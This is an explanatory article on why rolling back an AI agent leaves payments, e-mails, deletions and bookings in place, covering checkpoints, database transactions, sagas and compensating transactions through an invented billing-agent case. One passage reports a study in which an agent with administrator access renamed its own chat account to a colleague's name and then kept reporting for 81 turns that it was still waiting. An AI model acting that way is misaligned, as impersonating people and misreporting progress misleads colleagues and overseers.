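# Why rolling back an AI agent does not undo its effects on the outside world

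## What a rollback restores and what an agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools. Rolling back an agent means restoring an earlier version or saved state of something its operator controls, which may be the code, the model, the prompt (its written instructions), the agent's memory or a database. Software teams use rollbacks because returning to the last working version is usually the fastest way to stop a fault. When an agent sends messages, moves money, deletes data or places orders with other companies, a rollback still stops the fault, but everything the agent did beforehand remains. The payments have gone through, the messages are in other people's inboxes, and the operator cannot rewrite the records of either.

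A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program carries out the actions requested in that text. Each request to a program or service, such as looking up a customer, charging a card or sending an e-mail, is a tool call. The program passes the result back to the model, which then chooses the next call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of this loop, the "reason and act" or ReAct pattern, in which the agent picks one activity, executes it, observes the result, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

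Some tool calls only read, while others change something outside the agent's own memory. Such a change is a side effect, whether or not anyone wanted it. It often happens in a service run by another organisation, the provider, such as a payment company or a courier's booking system. The provider keeps its own records, and its systems determine when a change to them becomes final, which is the commit. The system that holds the change can drop it before the commit, but afterwards can only make a further change.

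Perera and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to book a flight, a hotel and a car. The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but the car booking fails. The user has paid for two parts of a trip that cannot go ahead, and restarting the agent does not cancel those bookings, because the airline and the hotel hold them.

Restarting an agent can restore its own state. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of that state from which the agent can start again. They include the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, and sometimes the files the agent was working on. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents execute tasks, distinguishes two layers. The "epistemic state" is the agent's context and accumulated information, which the operator can always cut back to an earlier point. The "world state" is the changes the agent has caused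 in its environment, and how much of it anyone can roll back depends on the action.

### Three operations with one name

People use the word rollback for at least three operations, and each rewrites a different set of records.

Operations staff usually use "rollback" to mean pointing the live service at the previous code, model or prompt, so that the next request goes to that version. This changes only the operator's own configuration. Wang and Qi's *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) lists four parts of an agent that the platform of their company, Uniphore, can change: prompts, tool definitions, skills and model weights. New weights need human approval, but edits to the other three may go live without it. The platform can reverse any of these changes by writing the old value back or, for weights, by switching to the previous set. These reversals don't take back answers that users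 have already received or calls that the agent has already made.

Wang and Qi also measured how many task outcomes a change to an agent alters while it is live. They used 50 test tasks in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Because the agent and the simulated customers both behave partly at random, 8% of the tasks came out differently between two rounds with the same unchanged agent. With three automatically written prompt changes, tested one at a time, 24%, 28% and 24% of the tasks came out differently. On average, that is 17 percentage points above the random variation, with a 95% interval from 8 to 27. Restoring the saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, as far as the test could detect, but the tasks it had handled in the meantime kept their altered outcomes. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes flipped one way and 18 the other, so an operator watching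 only the average success rate would have noticed very little. The experiment covered prompt edits on a benchmark with no real customers, and the 17 points measure how many outcomes a change affects, not how much harm it does. Wang and Qi regard their measure as a lower bound for live systems, where an agent may also have issued refunds.

Developers who build agents more often use "rollback" to mean restoring a checkpoint, which resets the agent's memory of what it has done and sometimes its files. In Google's Agent Development Kit, a developer who has sent requests A, B and C can rewind to the point before B, according to the documentation page *Rewind sessions for agents*. The kit then resets the session's state and files to what they were after A. It does not reset state shared between sessions, and the developer is responsible for restoring any external system that a tool has changed.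 The kit keeps B and C in its log but omits them from what it later sends to the model. If the agent placed an order during B, the order still exists, but the agent continues without that information.

A checkpoint may not cover everything even on the operator's machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, but it tracks only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, so rewinding does not undo file changes or deletions made by shell commands. *L3M* (2026) describes a design for an agent runtime in which a rewind restores the files that the runtime has journaled but cannot undo a web request that has left the host machine.

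The everyday idea that a rollback makes things as if they had never happened comes from the database transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. For example, moving 100 dollars between two accounts at one bank takes a debit and a credit, and the bank must never end up with only one of them. While the transaction is open, the database keeps the earlier content of every row the transaction changes. If a step fails, the database aborts the transaction and writes the earlier content back. A transaction cannot be aborted after it commits, and an abort never reverses anything outside the database. If a program sends an e-mail while a transaction is open, a later abort does not recall it. The database researcher Jim Gray called steps like sending that e-mail real actions.

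### An invented example: the billing agent

The following case is invented. A company uses an agent to bill its customers. The agent charges cards through a payment company, sends receipts through a mail service, books courier pick-ups through a partner's service and tidies the company's own customer database. At 09:00 the operations team switches the agent to a new model version. At 12:00 somebody notices that the bills are wrong, and the team reverts to the old version. In those three hours the agent has

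- charged 400 customers 60 dollars each instead of 50, so that it has collected 24,000 dollars where 20,000 were due;
- e-mailed each of the 400 a receipt for 60 dollars;
- deleted 30 customer records that it took for duplicates, each deletion committing at once;
- booked 20 courier pick-ups.

The reversal at 12:00 works as intended, and the next customer pays 50 dollars. The table shows what each kind of rollback would do about the remaining effects.

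| What changed between 09:00 and 12:00 | Who holds the record | Does redeploying the old version restore it? | Does restoring the agent's 09:00 checkpoint restore it? | Does aborting a database transaction restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version in use | The company | Yes | No | No |
| The agent's memory of the morning | The company | No | Yes | No |
| 400 charges of 60 dollars | The payment company and the customers' banks | No | No | No |
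| 400 receipts | The mail service and the customers | No | No | No |
| 30 deleted customer records | The company | No | No | Only before each deletion commits, so not at 12:00 |
| 20 courier pick-ups | The courier partner | No | No | No |

Restoring the 09:00 checkpoint could make matters worse. The agent had not yet billed any of the 400 customers at 09:00, so its restored memory has no record of the charges it made by noon. If the team lets it carry on, it starts the billing run again. LangChain's *Use time-travel*, a guide to the agent framework LangGraph, warns that when a developer resumes from an earlier checkpoint, only the steps after it run again, and their requests to outside services "fire again" and may return different results. The billing agent would therefore charge each card a second time, unless the first request carried an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment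 company recognise a repeat.

The 30 customer records have the best chance of recovery, because the company owns the database and presumably has a backup. Loading the whole 09:00 backup would bring the records back, but it would also remove every legitimate change since 09:00, such as new customers and corrected addresses, along with the company's own entries for the 400 charges, which the payment company would still have on record. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports a small version of this problem in a test database. An agent's tool created a table, and someone else's row was added to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly its starting condition but destroyed the row. Copying only the 30 missing records from the backup avoids this loss, if somebody can identify them.

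Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a state exactly, which explain most of the "no" entries in the table. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without another person stepping in. Outside parties must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

- The charges fail on the second requirement, since the company cannot edit a bank's ledger, and on the third as soon as a customer looks at a statement.
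- The receipts fail on the third even if the company has a perfect copy of every message.
- The pick-ups depend on the partner's consent, and by noon a van may have set out.
- The deleted records can meet all three. If one of the 30 customers tried to log in at 11:00 and could not, though, restoring the record does not remove that experience.

The company can still counteract the old action with a new one, such as a 10-dollar refund or a cancelled pick-up. Database researchers call this a compensating transaction. It adds to the record without erasing anything, so the customer's statement shows a charge and then a refund.

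Researchers studying agents have paid little attention to any of these repairs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions and found some kind of rollback mechanism in 27. That count includes reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing a committed outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider 27 almost certainly too high a count for undoing outside effects alone. They present their collection as a map of one area, not a census, so the proportion is a rough guide to where researchers have put their effort, not a measure of how common rollback is in deployed products.

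### Why the reverse sequence does not exist beforehand

Very little of this is unique to agents. An ordinary billing program with the wrong price in it would also charge 400 people 60 dollars, and reverting the program would also leave the charges in place. But the developers of an ordinary program know its steps in advance, because they wrote them in a fixed order, perhaps with a few branches. If the program charges the card, sends the receipt and then books the pick-up, they can write and test matching steps before launch to reverse those actions.

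An agent's model decides the order of its steps while the program is running. For one customer, the billing agent charges the card and sends the receipt. For another, it first finds two similar records, deletes one, and charges the card on the other. Undoing the second case means restoring the deleted record before working out whose card to refund. Perera and colleagues call it "untenable" to ask developers to write such recovery code in advance, since they would have to anticipate every path the agent might take. Order also matters when several agents work together, because one may already have used data that another produced, and reversing the steps in the wrong order can cause new side effects.

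Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, logs every tool call. After a failure that it can't get around by retrying or finding an alternative, it works backwards through the log to reverse the calls. This deals with the unknown order, but somebody, or a language model, must still have identified for each tool another tool that reverses it, as cancelling a flight reverses booking one. Where RAC finds no reversing tool, it assumes that the original tool has no side effects, which its designers acknowledge is a simplification. In the billing case, the refund and the cancelled pick-up would have reversing tools, but sending an e-mail has none, so a recovery built on that assumption would skip all 400 receipts.

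## The theory of actions that cannot be undone

Database researchers faced the problem of actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an e-mail, long before AI agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray, then at the computer maker Tandem, sorted the actions inside a transaction into three kinds according to what must happen to each if the transaction aborts.

- An unprotected action needs no undoing. Gray's examples are operations on temporary files and the sending of intermediate messages.
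- A protected action is one that the system can undo, and must undo. Ordinary changes to a database belong here.
- A real action stays done. Gray's examples are operations on physical devices, such as cash dispensers and airplane wings, and also the commit of a transaction.

Committing a transaction is irreversible, like dispensing cash, because the transaction can no longer be aborted. Gray traces this to contract law, in which the parties cannot annul a lawful contract and have to correct a bad deal through further dealings.

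### Why undo stops at the recipient

When a database aborts a transaction, it uses a log to restore the earlier content. Each log entry names the transaction and the object and records the object's old and new values. If the billing agent raises a customer's balance from 0 to 60 dollars, the entry holds both numbers, and an abort returns the balance to 0. Gray compares the log to the ball of string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth. The string led Theseus back to the entrance but did not revive the Minotaur he had killed, just as the log can restore the database but cannot reverse effects outside it.

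Now suppose the agent e-mails the customer a receipt. The company's log can show that the message went out, but it holds no old value to restore, because the change was in the customer's inbox, which the company can't read or write. An hour later the customer forwards the receipt to an accountant, who enters 60 dollars in the customer's books. The company doesn't know about the accountant, so it could not list all the consequences it would need to correct.

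Within a single system, designers can prevent such consequences or try to trace and undo them. Gray considers a transaction that reads the output of another transaction before that other transaction aborts. The database would have to undo the reader too, which it can't do if the reader has already committed. Databases therefore lock changed records so that no other transaction can read them until the change is committed.

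*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar problem, called rollback propagation, in programs that work together by exchanging messages. If a program goes back to a point before it sent a message, the recipient has a message that the sender's restored state has no record of sending. The recipient must then go back too, and so must any program that has since received a message from it. In the worst case, every program returns to the beginning and all the work is lost.

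Rollback works only if every recipient can be rolled back too. Elnozahy and colleagues call everything that can't be rolled back the "outside world". Their examples are a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has paid out.

An agent can reach this limit in the middle of one task. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars to find possible meeting times, then picks a time and sends the invitations. The calendar data turns out to have been out of date. The software allows a rollback of the first step, and the assistant can then produce a correct list of times. But the invitations have already gone out, and they may name a time that is not on the correct list.

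### Holding an output back until it is safe

A system can't take back its outputs, so before it sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails afterwards. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem, citing Strom and Yemini's 1985 work on recovery in distributed systems.

Suppose a cash machine deducts 100 dollars from an account in its working memory, pays out the notes and crashes before saving the deduction. It restarts from its last saved state, in which the account still has the 100 dollars, so the customer can withdraw them again. The remedy is to save the deduction before dispensing the notes. Strom and Yemini consider a recovery correct if the system's internal state agrees with what outsiders saw before the failure. The system has to reach that agreement by adjusting its own state, because it cannot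 undo what happened outside it.

A program that may restart from an earlier state has to save the result of any unpredictable step before it shows anything that depends on that result. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, imagine a program that tosses a coin and prints the result. It prints "heads", crashes, restarts from a state before the toss and prints "tails". Either output is correct, but no correct run prints both. An agent's model makes an unpredictable choice at almost every step, so the agent would have to save each chosen tool call before making it.

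Making an output safe to release delays it. In the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, which covers the technique Strom and Yemini described, a message may leave the system only after the system has logged every earlier message that contributed to it. Acknowledgements count as outputs too, so a terminal may time out waiting for one. The delay can be small, though. Lowell and colleagues protected several real applications against simple crashes while adding 0 to 12% to their running time.

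Saving first can also fail. If the cash machine saves the deduction and crashes before the dispenser opens, its records show a payout that never happened. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tests both orders in agent frameworks by interrupting each workflow between the outside action and the checkpoint, then resuming with the framework's own recovery. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the checkpoint came first. Lowell and colleagues tolerate repeated outputs in their theory because preventing them is very hard and users can probably overlook them. That is reasonable for a line of text on a screen, but not for a 60-dollar charge.

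### Crashes and wrong decisions

Output commit protects against a program losing its record of what it has done. Elnozahy and colleagues limit their survey to "fail-stop" failures, in which a program loses its working memory and stops. In the billing case, nothing crashed. The agent requested 60 dollars, the payment company carried out the request as sent, and every log recorded it accurately. If the agent had saved its state before each charge, as output commit requires, the saved state would have included the wrong price.

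Lowell and colleagues studied a case between the two, in which a bug corrupts a program's data and the program keeps running for a while before it crashes. To recover, the program must save its state before each output, so that it doesn't contradict itself later, and it must return to a state from before the corruption, or it will crash in the same way again. It cannot do both if it produced an output between the corruption and the crash. The two requirements conflicted in more than 90% of application faults, which made recovery without the programmer's help impossible. Lowell and colleagues still assume that a faulty program crashes before it shows a wrong result, but the billing agent showed 400 wrong results without crashing first.

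*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent error of this kind from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. Each command worked, and no step would have triggered crash recovery. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

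They also measured how late errors surface in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again.

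A language model made these judgements, one run at a time, and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. Human annotators had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those the model placed the origin of the error earlier than they did. Wang and colleagues don't count this as disagreement, because the model was looking for the first deviation and the humans for the step whose correction would have saved the run. Most of the tasks were question-answering, so the figures are evidence about when errors come to light, but they don't measure how often errors reach outsiders.

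*ACRFence* (2026), a paper on restoring agents from checkpoints, treats a restore's failure to undo outside effects as an instance of the output commit problem. That fits an agent that crashes after placing an order. When the agent has made a wrong decision, holding back its output helps only if somebody notices the error before the output is sent. If the billing company had held every charge for an hour, and the agent worked at an even pace, about 133 of the 400 charges would still have been waiting at noon. The team could have dropped those, but the other 267 would already have been sent. A three-hour hold would have caught all 400, but it would also have delayed every correct charge by three hours.

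Long holds also interfere with other work. Gray's rule was to postpone real actions until the commit, and the transactions he knew at large airlines and banks lasted a second or two. He expected trouble from transactions that last days, because the frequency of deadlocks, in which transactions wait indefinitely for each other's locks, rises with the fourth power of transaction size. He proposed letting other transactions see the results of unfinished ones, which gives up the protection the locks provided.

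### Classes of reversibility for agents

Gray needed another category for dealings with other organisations. When a travel agent books a flight, the airline regards the booking as a complete transaction, so the travel agent cannot abort it alone and has to run a compensating transaction, such as a cancellation. Several 2026 papers classify AI agents' actions similarly. *Revisable by Design* sorts them into four classes and distinguishes the agent's memory, which can always be restored, from the world, which can be only partly restored. The paper is about users who change their instructions while the agent is working, but the same difficulties arise in undoing an agent's mistake.

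| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost when the action no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, setting a flag | That of the inverse, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending an e-mail and then a correction; booking a ticket and cancelling for a fee | Always above zero |
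| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment; deleting unique data without a backup | The agent cannot fully meet the new instructions |

"Idempotent" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, where it means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching a setting to "on" is idempotent in the ordinary sense, but it changes the world, and the table lists it as "reversible".

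The paper's central proposition gives the costs in the last column. These follow directly from the definitions, so the proposition is only as reliable as the labels on the tools. The paper claims that once an action has happened, a better model or planner cannot reduce the unavoidable cost of correcting it. Only different tools can, such as a service that adds a way to cancel. A better model may still make fewer wrong calls.

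The paper also derives a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If the billing agent has four tools, for looking up customers, drafting bills, charging cards and sending receipts, its ratio is 0.5. According to a corollary, a 20-step run should then contain on average at least 10 actions with unavoidable costs. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it makes 18 lookups, charges one card and sends one receipt, it takes only 2 such actions, so the ratio describes the agent's tools better than its behavior.

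To test the theory, the researchers ran an agent 1,008 times on simulated tasks such as planning an event, and changed the instructions just after the agent first took an action it could not exactly reverse. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for it and re-plans from there. A separate language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.07 and discarded 0.78 steps per run, while compensating for everything and starting again averaged 3.17 and discarded 11.41. An agent that had the new instructions from the start scored 3.79.

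When every tool was idempotent or reversible, the method came within 0.19 points of that agent. When compensable or irreversible tools were available, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points, though it did not widen steadily as their share grew. In a separate test with a script in place of the model, starting again wasted no steps if the change came before any compensable or irreversible action, and an average of 7.67 steps if it came after all of them. The tools were simulated, and the researchers had labelled each one in advance. The results therefore support the method's bookkeeping, but they do not show how it would perform if an outside company refused a cancellation.

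### Whether irreversibility belongs to the action

Comparing classification schemes casts doubt on fixed labels, which assume that an action's class stays the same wherever and whenever the agent performs it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate software through its screens, classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses only two classes and calls an action irreversible if the runtime, the software that runs the agent, cannot restore the earlier state by itself.

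| Action | *Revisable by Design* | *Task-State Governance* | *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Compensable, by a correction | Compensatable, by a cancellation message | Irreversible |
| Deleting data | Irreversible if the data is unique and has no backup | Irreversible for account archives | Irreversible in a remote store that the runtime does not control |
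| Paying | Irreversible once settled | Irreversible once settled | Irreversible on a blockchain |

The message row differs because the definitions differ. "Compensable" requires only that the customer end up well enough informed, which a correction may achieve, but the runtime still can't remove the first message from the inbox.

The class in the deletion row depends on whether a copy exists and who holds it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that copies an agent's workspace to a repository outside it after each step, so restoring an earlier step brings back deleted files. The delete command is the same with or without the repository, and the repository covers only the files it tracks inside the workspace directory. Ding and colleagues say that outside effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own what it has changed.

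*POLAR* (2026) recounts a definition from classical planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions towards a goal. An action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the starting state. Whether such a sequence exists depends on who is acting. For example, a payment company may be able to cancel a charge in its own records when the merchant cannot.

Whether an action can be undone depends as much on timing as on ownership. Both entries for ordinary payments contain the word "settled", so the same payment may belong in another class an hour earlier. Many providers also set a time limit for taking an action back. In Yang and colleagues' scheduling example, rolling back the list of meeting times is harmless until the invitations go out. The calendar lookup itself has not changed by then, but a later, committed step has relied on it.

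Yang and colleagues' system therefore decides at the time of failure whether a rollback is valid. It refuses to restore a step if a later committed step has used its output, or if the restore would cross an effect that developers have marked as off limits. When it refuses, it reruns the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as safe but wasteful. Rerunning is safe for steps that only compute something, but a rerun that sends invitations would send them twice unless the calendar service recognises the repeat. The system relies on developers to mark the boundaries by hand, and it does not look for errors that produce no visible failure.

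Some effects, such as a customer having read a receipt, are irreversible no matter who holds the record. Most actions in the billing case are not irreversible in that absolute sense. For those, it makes sense to treat reversibility as what Waghmare and Sufi call a "declared recovery contract", which states what a particular deployment can restore and is valid only while its guarantees hold. Their software sorts each proposed call into one of five classes, R0 to R4, and by default asks for approval before any call in R2 to R4.

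This classification is separate from any judgement of how serious an action is, because a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation takes effect. For example, an overcharge can make a customer's rent payment bounce before the refund arrives a week later.

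## How compensating transactions and sagas work, and what they leave

A 10-dollar refund counteracts one overcharge, but an agent's task usually has several steps, with records held by several organisations. To correct the whole task, somebody has to know which steps went through, in what order to counteract them, and what to do if a correction fails. Database researchers developed a scheme for this in the 1980s, though at first mainly to improve speed. Long transactions hold parts of a database for long periods, and in *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) wanted to stop them from delaying shorter, more common ones.

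Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction commits separately, and other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the steps that did.

### From the first step to the last, and back

Call the steps T1 to Tn, and let C1 be the transaction that counteracts T1, C2 the one that counteracts T2, and so on. A saga then runs in one of two ways:

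- T1, T2, ..., Tn
- T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1, where j is smaller than n

The first line shows a successful saga. In the second, the step after Tj fails. That step is itself a transaction, so it leaves nothing behind when it aborts, and the compensations start from Tj, the last step that committed. Tn needs no compensation in this scheme because the saga is complete once Tn commits.

Suppose the billing agent charges a customer's card (T1) and e-mails a receipt (T2), then tries to book a courier pick-up (T3), which fails because the courier has no van available. The saga e-mails the customer to disregard the receipt (C2) and then refunds the 60 dollars (C1). The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may rely on an earlier one. If an agent opens an account for a customer with the payment company and then charges a card through that account, closing the account first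 could leave no way to issue the refund.

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system retries the failed step from a saved point and continues towards Tn. Forward recovery suits a temporary fault if repeating the step does no harm. If the courier's booking service is down for five minutes, retrying takes less work than refunding. But retrying will not help if the courier does not serve the customer's town, so the system has to run the compensations.

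*ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), a formal framework for describing kinds of transaction, expresses the links between a saga and its compensations as dependencies. One kind prevents a transaction from beginning until another has committed, so a refund has to wait for its charge. A second prevents a transaction from beginning until another has aborted, so the refund also has to wait until the saga has failed. A third requires one transaction to commit if another aborts, so once the saga has failed, the refund has to go through.

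Unlike an ordinary database transaction, a saga makes each step visible as soon as that step commits, so the customer may see the 60-dollar charge on a statement while the agent is still trying to book the courier.

The guarantee also covers only sagas that stop partway. On the billing agent's bad morning, every charge and receipt went through, so if the agent had run each customer's bill as a saga, every saga would have finished without triggering a compensation. The team could still use the refund and cancellation steps it had written for failures, but somebody would have to decide at noon to run them on sagas that had already succeeded.

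### When a compensation is sound

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) deals with transactions that commit "erroneously", meaning that the system found nothing wrong with them but people later discovered outside reasons why they should not have committed. Standard database recovery cannot undo such transactions.

Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have prompted the shop to order more stock from its supplier and add the customer to its mailing list, and the return does not automatically cancel either. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets a full refund or store credit, whether the supplier's order stands, and whether the customer stays on the list. They conclude that a compensation undoes a transaction in meaning without physically restoring the earlier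 state. It guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the sale.

The supplier's order is called a dependent transaction because it read data the sale had changed and acted on it. Compensation is meant to leave the work of dependent transactions intact instead of aborting them along with the original. If no other transaction has read the changed data, compensation should amount to a plain undo.

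They then define a strict test, under which a compensation is sound if two runs from the same starting state, S, end in the same state. The first run, X, consists of the original transaction, the transactions that depended on it, and the compensation. The second run, Y, consists of only the dependent transactions. In symbols, the condition is X(S) = Y(S).

The billing case shows how a compensation can pass or fail this test. Suppose a correct charge would have left the customer with 50 dollars in the bank, but the agent overcharges by 10 and leaves 40. If the customer then spends 30 on groceries, 10 dollars remain, and the refund brings the balance to 20. The customer would also have had 20 without the overcharge, so the refund is sound. But if the customer instead tries to pay a 45-dollar phone bill, the bank rejects the payment because the account holds only 40. After the refund, the customer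 has 50 dollars and an unpaid bill, whereas without the overcharge they would have had 5 dollars and a paid bill. This refund fails the test because it returns the right amount but does not reverse the bank's rejection.

The difference is whether the order of events matters. Adding 10 and subtracting 30 give the same result in either order. Korth and colleagues prove that a compensation is sound if each of its operations can be swapped with each operation of the dependent transactions without changing the result. The phone bill fails this condition because the bank checks the balance before paying, and the check gives a different result before the refund than after it.

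Korth and colleagues find some unsound compensations intuitively acceptable. In one such example, a flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. One customer reserves the last 5 seats, so a second customer who asks for 3 is turned away, which makes 11 rejections. The first customer then cancels, and 95 seats are taken again. Without the first reservation, the second customer would have had seats, and the flight would have ended with 98 seats taken and 10 rejections. The compensation is unsound because these outcomes differ.

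Korth and colleagues therefore define weaker forms of soundness, in which the two final states only have to share some property, such as having no more reservations than seats. Even these weaker forms require dependent transactions to meet conditions that they call quite severe, and they admit that many transactions in practical systems would not meet them. They advise showing data that may still change only to transactions that qualify. A company can do that inside its own database, but it can't choose who acts on a customer's bank balance. Their analysis also leaves out what Gray called real actions.

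Once the log records that a compensation has started, the system must complete it. If the computer crashes partway through, the system should resume the compensation where it stopped instead of undoing it. Korth and colleagues explain that a transaction can either commit or abort, and that a compensation exists to reverse that choice after the fact, so they see no sense in allowing a further reversal. They also require that other transactions see the data either before the compensation or after it, never halfway through.

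A database can hide partial changes and ensure they can be undone, because it controls the locks and the log. A billing company working through outside providers can do neither. Its customers may see the refund before or after the corrected receipt, and a payment company can permanently refuse a refund. arc42, a resource for software architects, treats a failing compensation as a normal hazard of sagas. The program that coordinates the saga retries the compensation and, if the failure is permanent, alerts a human operator.

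### Where to put the step that cannot be undone

A saga as first described needs a compensation for every step but the last. Some steps have none, and in the early 1990s researchers working on transactions that span several separately managed databases looked for ways to include them. *Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management* (Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz, 1992) describes such a system, in which a central program controls the transactions that cross database boundaries and each database runs its local ones independently. An agent that calls several providers is in a similar position to the central program, with even less influence over the providers.

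The model of Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues allows steps with and without a compensation in the same transaction. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, use two kinds of step, those that a system can compensate and those that it can retry. A retriable step is one that is certain to commit eventually if the system repeats it often enough. A step that is neither compensable nor retriable is called the pivot, and the order of a saga follows from these properties:

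1. All the compensable steps come first.
2. The pivot comes next, and a saga can have only one.
3. The retriable steps come last.

If a compensable step or the pivot fails, the system compensates for the steps before it, and the saga ends as if the customer had cancelled. Once the pivot has committed, the system can only go forward, which is always possible because every remaining step will eventually succeed. The coordinating program must therefore wait for confirmation of every compensable step before it starts the pivot.

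The limit of one pivot is a problem when an agent has to pay two suppliers by bank transfers that nobody can recall, and either bank may refuse its transfer. If the first transfer goes through and the bank refuses the second, the agent can't undo the first payment or complete the second. Swapping the order doesn't help, because either transfer may be refused. The designer has to change one of the steps, for example by having a third party hold the first payment until the second has cleared, which makes the first payment compensable.

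Under this rule, the billing agent would book the courier first, then charge the card, and send the receipt last. If the courier has no van, the agent has charged nobody and sent nothing. If the bank declines the card, the agent cancels the pick-up. If the mail service is down, the agent sends the receipt an hour later. In the earlier example, the agent booked the courier last, so the lack of a van led to a charge, a receipt, a retraction and a refund. arc42 likewise advises making payouts and e-mails, which a system can't retract, either the pivot or a retriable step after it.

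An agent's model chooses the order of its steps at run time, so the surrounding program has to enforce the ordering rule, for instance by blocking a receipt until the payment company has confirmed the charge. The designer can also be wrong to label a step "retriable". A receipt sent to an address that no longer exists will fail however often the agent sends it.

The rule would not have prevented the wrong bills either. It protects against steps that fail, but every charge of 60 dollars instead of 50 succeeded. Even with the steps in the best order, the agent would have sent the same 400 wrong receipts, only later in each saga.

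### The billing agent's compensation run

The numbers below are invented, like the rest of the billing case, but they illustrate the kind of work that remains after the team restores the old version at noon.

The team first has to decide how to compensate for a charge. In a strict saga, C1 would cancel T1 altogether, so the company would refund 60 dollars to each customer and then charge 50. It would send out 24,000 dollars and get 20,000 back if all the cards still worked. If the banks declined 8 of the new charges, the company would be 400 dollars short and would have to chase customers who had done nothing wrong. The team chooses to refund 10 dollars to each customer instead, which moves only 4,000 dollars and leaves the valid part of each charge alone.

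For each customer, the agent made the charge and then sent the receipt, so the saga formula, which undoes steps in reverse order, would correct the receipt first and refund the money second. The correction would then announce a refund that nobody had yet attempted, and for some customers it would turn out to be false. Nobody can take back a correction e-mail, so the team issues the refund first and writes to the customer once the payment company has accepted or rejected it. Breaking the reverse order is safe here because the refund does not depend on the receipt.

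| What the agent did | Compensation | Completed | Not completed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged 400 cards 60 dollars | Refund of 10 dollars | 396 | 4, because the card accounts have closed | A charge and a refund on each statement; 40 dollars still owed; any payments that bounced in between |
| E-mailed 400 receipts | Correction by e-mail | 394 | 6, because the messages bounced | The wrong receipt in each inbox, and any copies that customers forwarded |
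| Deleted 30 customer records | Copying each record back from the 09:00 backup | 27 | 3, because the customers had signed up again | A morning without an account; 3 pairs of records to merge |
| Booked 20 courier pick-ups | Cancellation | 18, of which 4 cost 8 dollars each | 2, because the vans had already collected | 32 dollars in fees; 2 parcels to bring back |

Of the 850 compensations, 835 (about 98%) go through without help. The other 15 need a person to ask the four customers with closed accounts where to send their 10 dollars, find another way to reach the six whose e-mail bounced, and arrange for the courier to return two parcels.

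The three customers who signed up again are the hardest to restore. By noon each has a new record, and one has entered a new address. Copying the old record back would create a duplicate, and overwriting the new record would lose the new address. Korth and colleagues offer a general rule. If only the original transaction changed an item, the compensation restores the old value. If only later transactions changed it, the compensation leaves it alone. If both did, the result should keep the later changes and drop the original one. Here, that means restoring the customer's order history from the backup and keeping the new address. The rule gives the right answer, but somebody still has to confirm that the two records belong to the same person.

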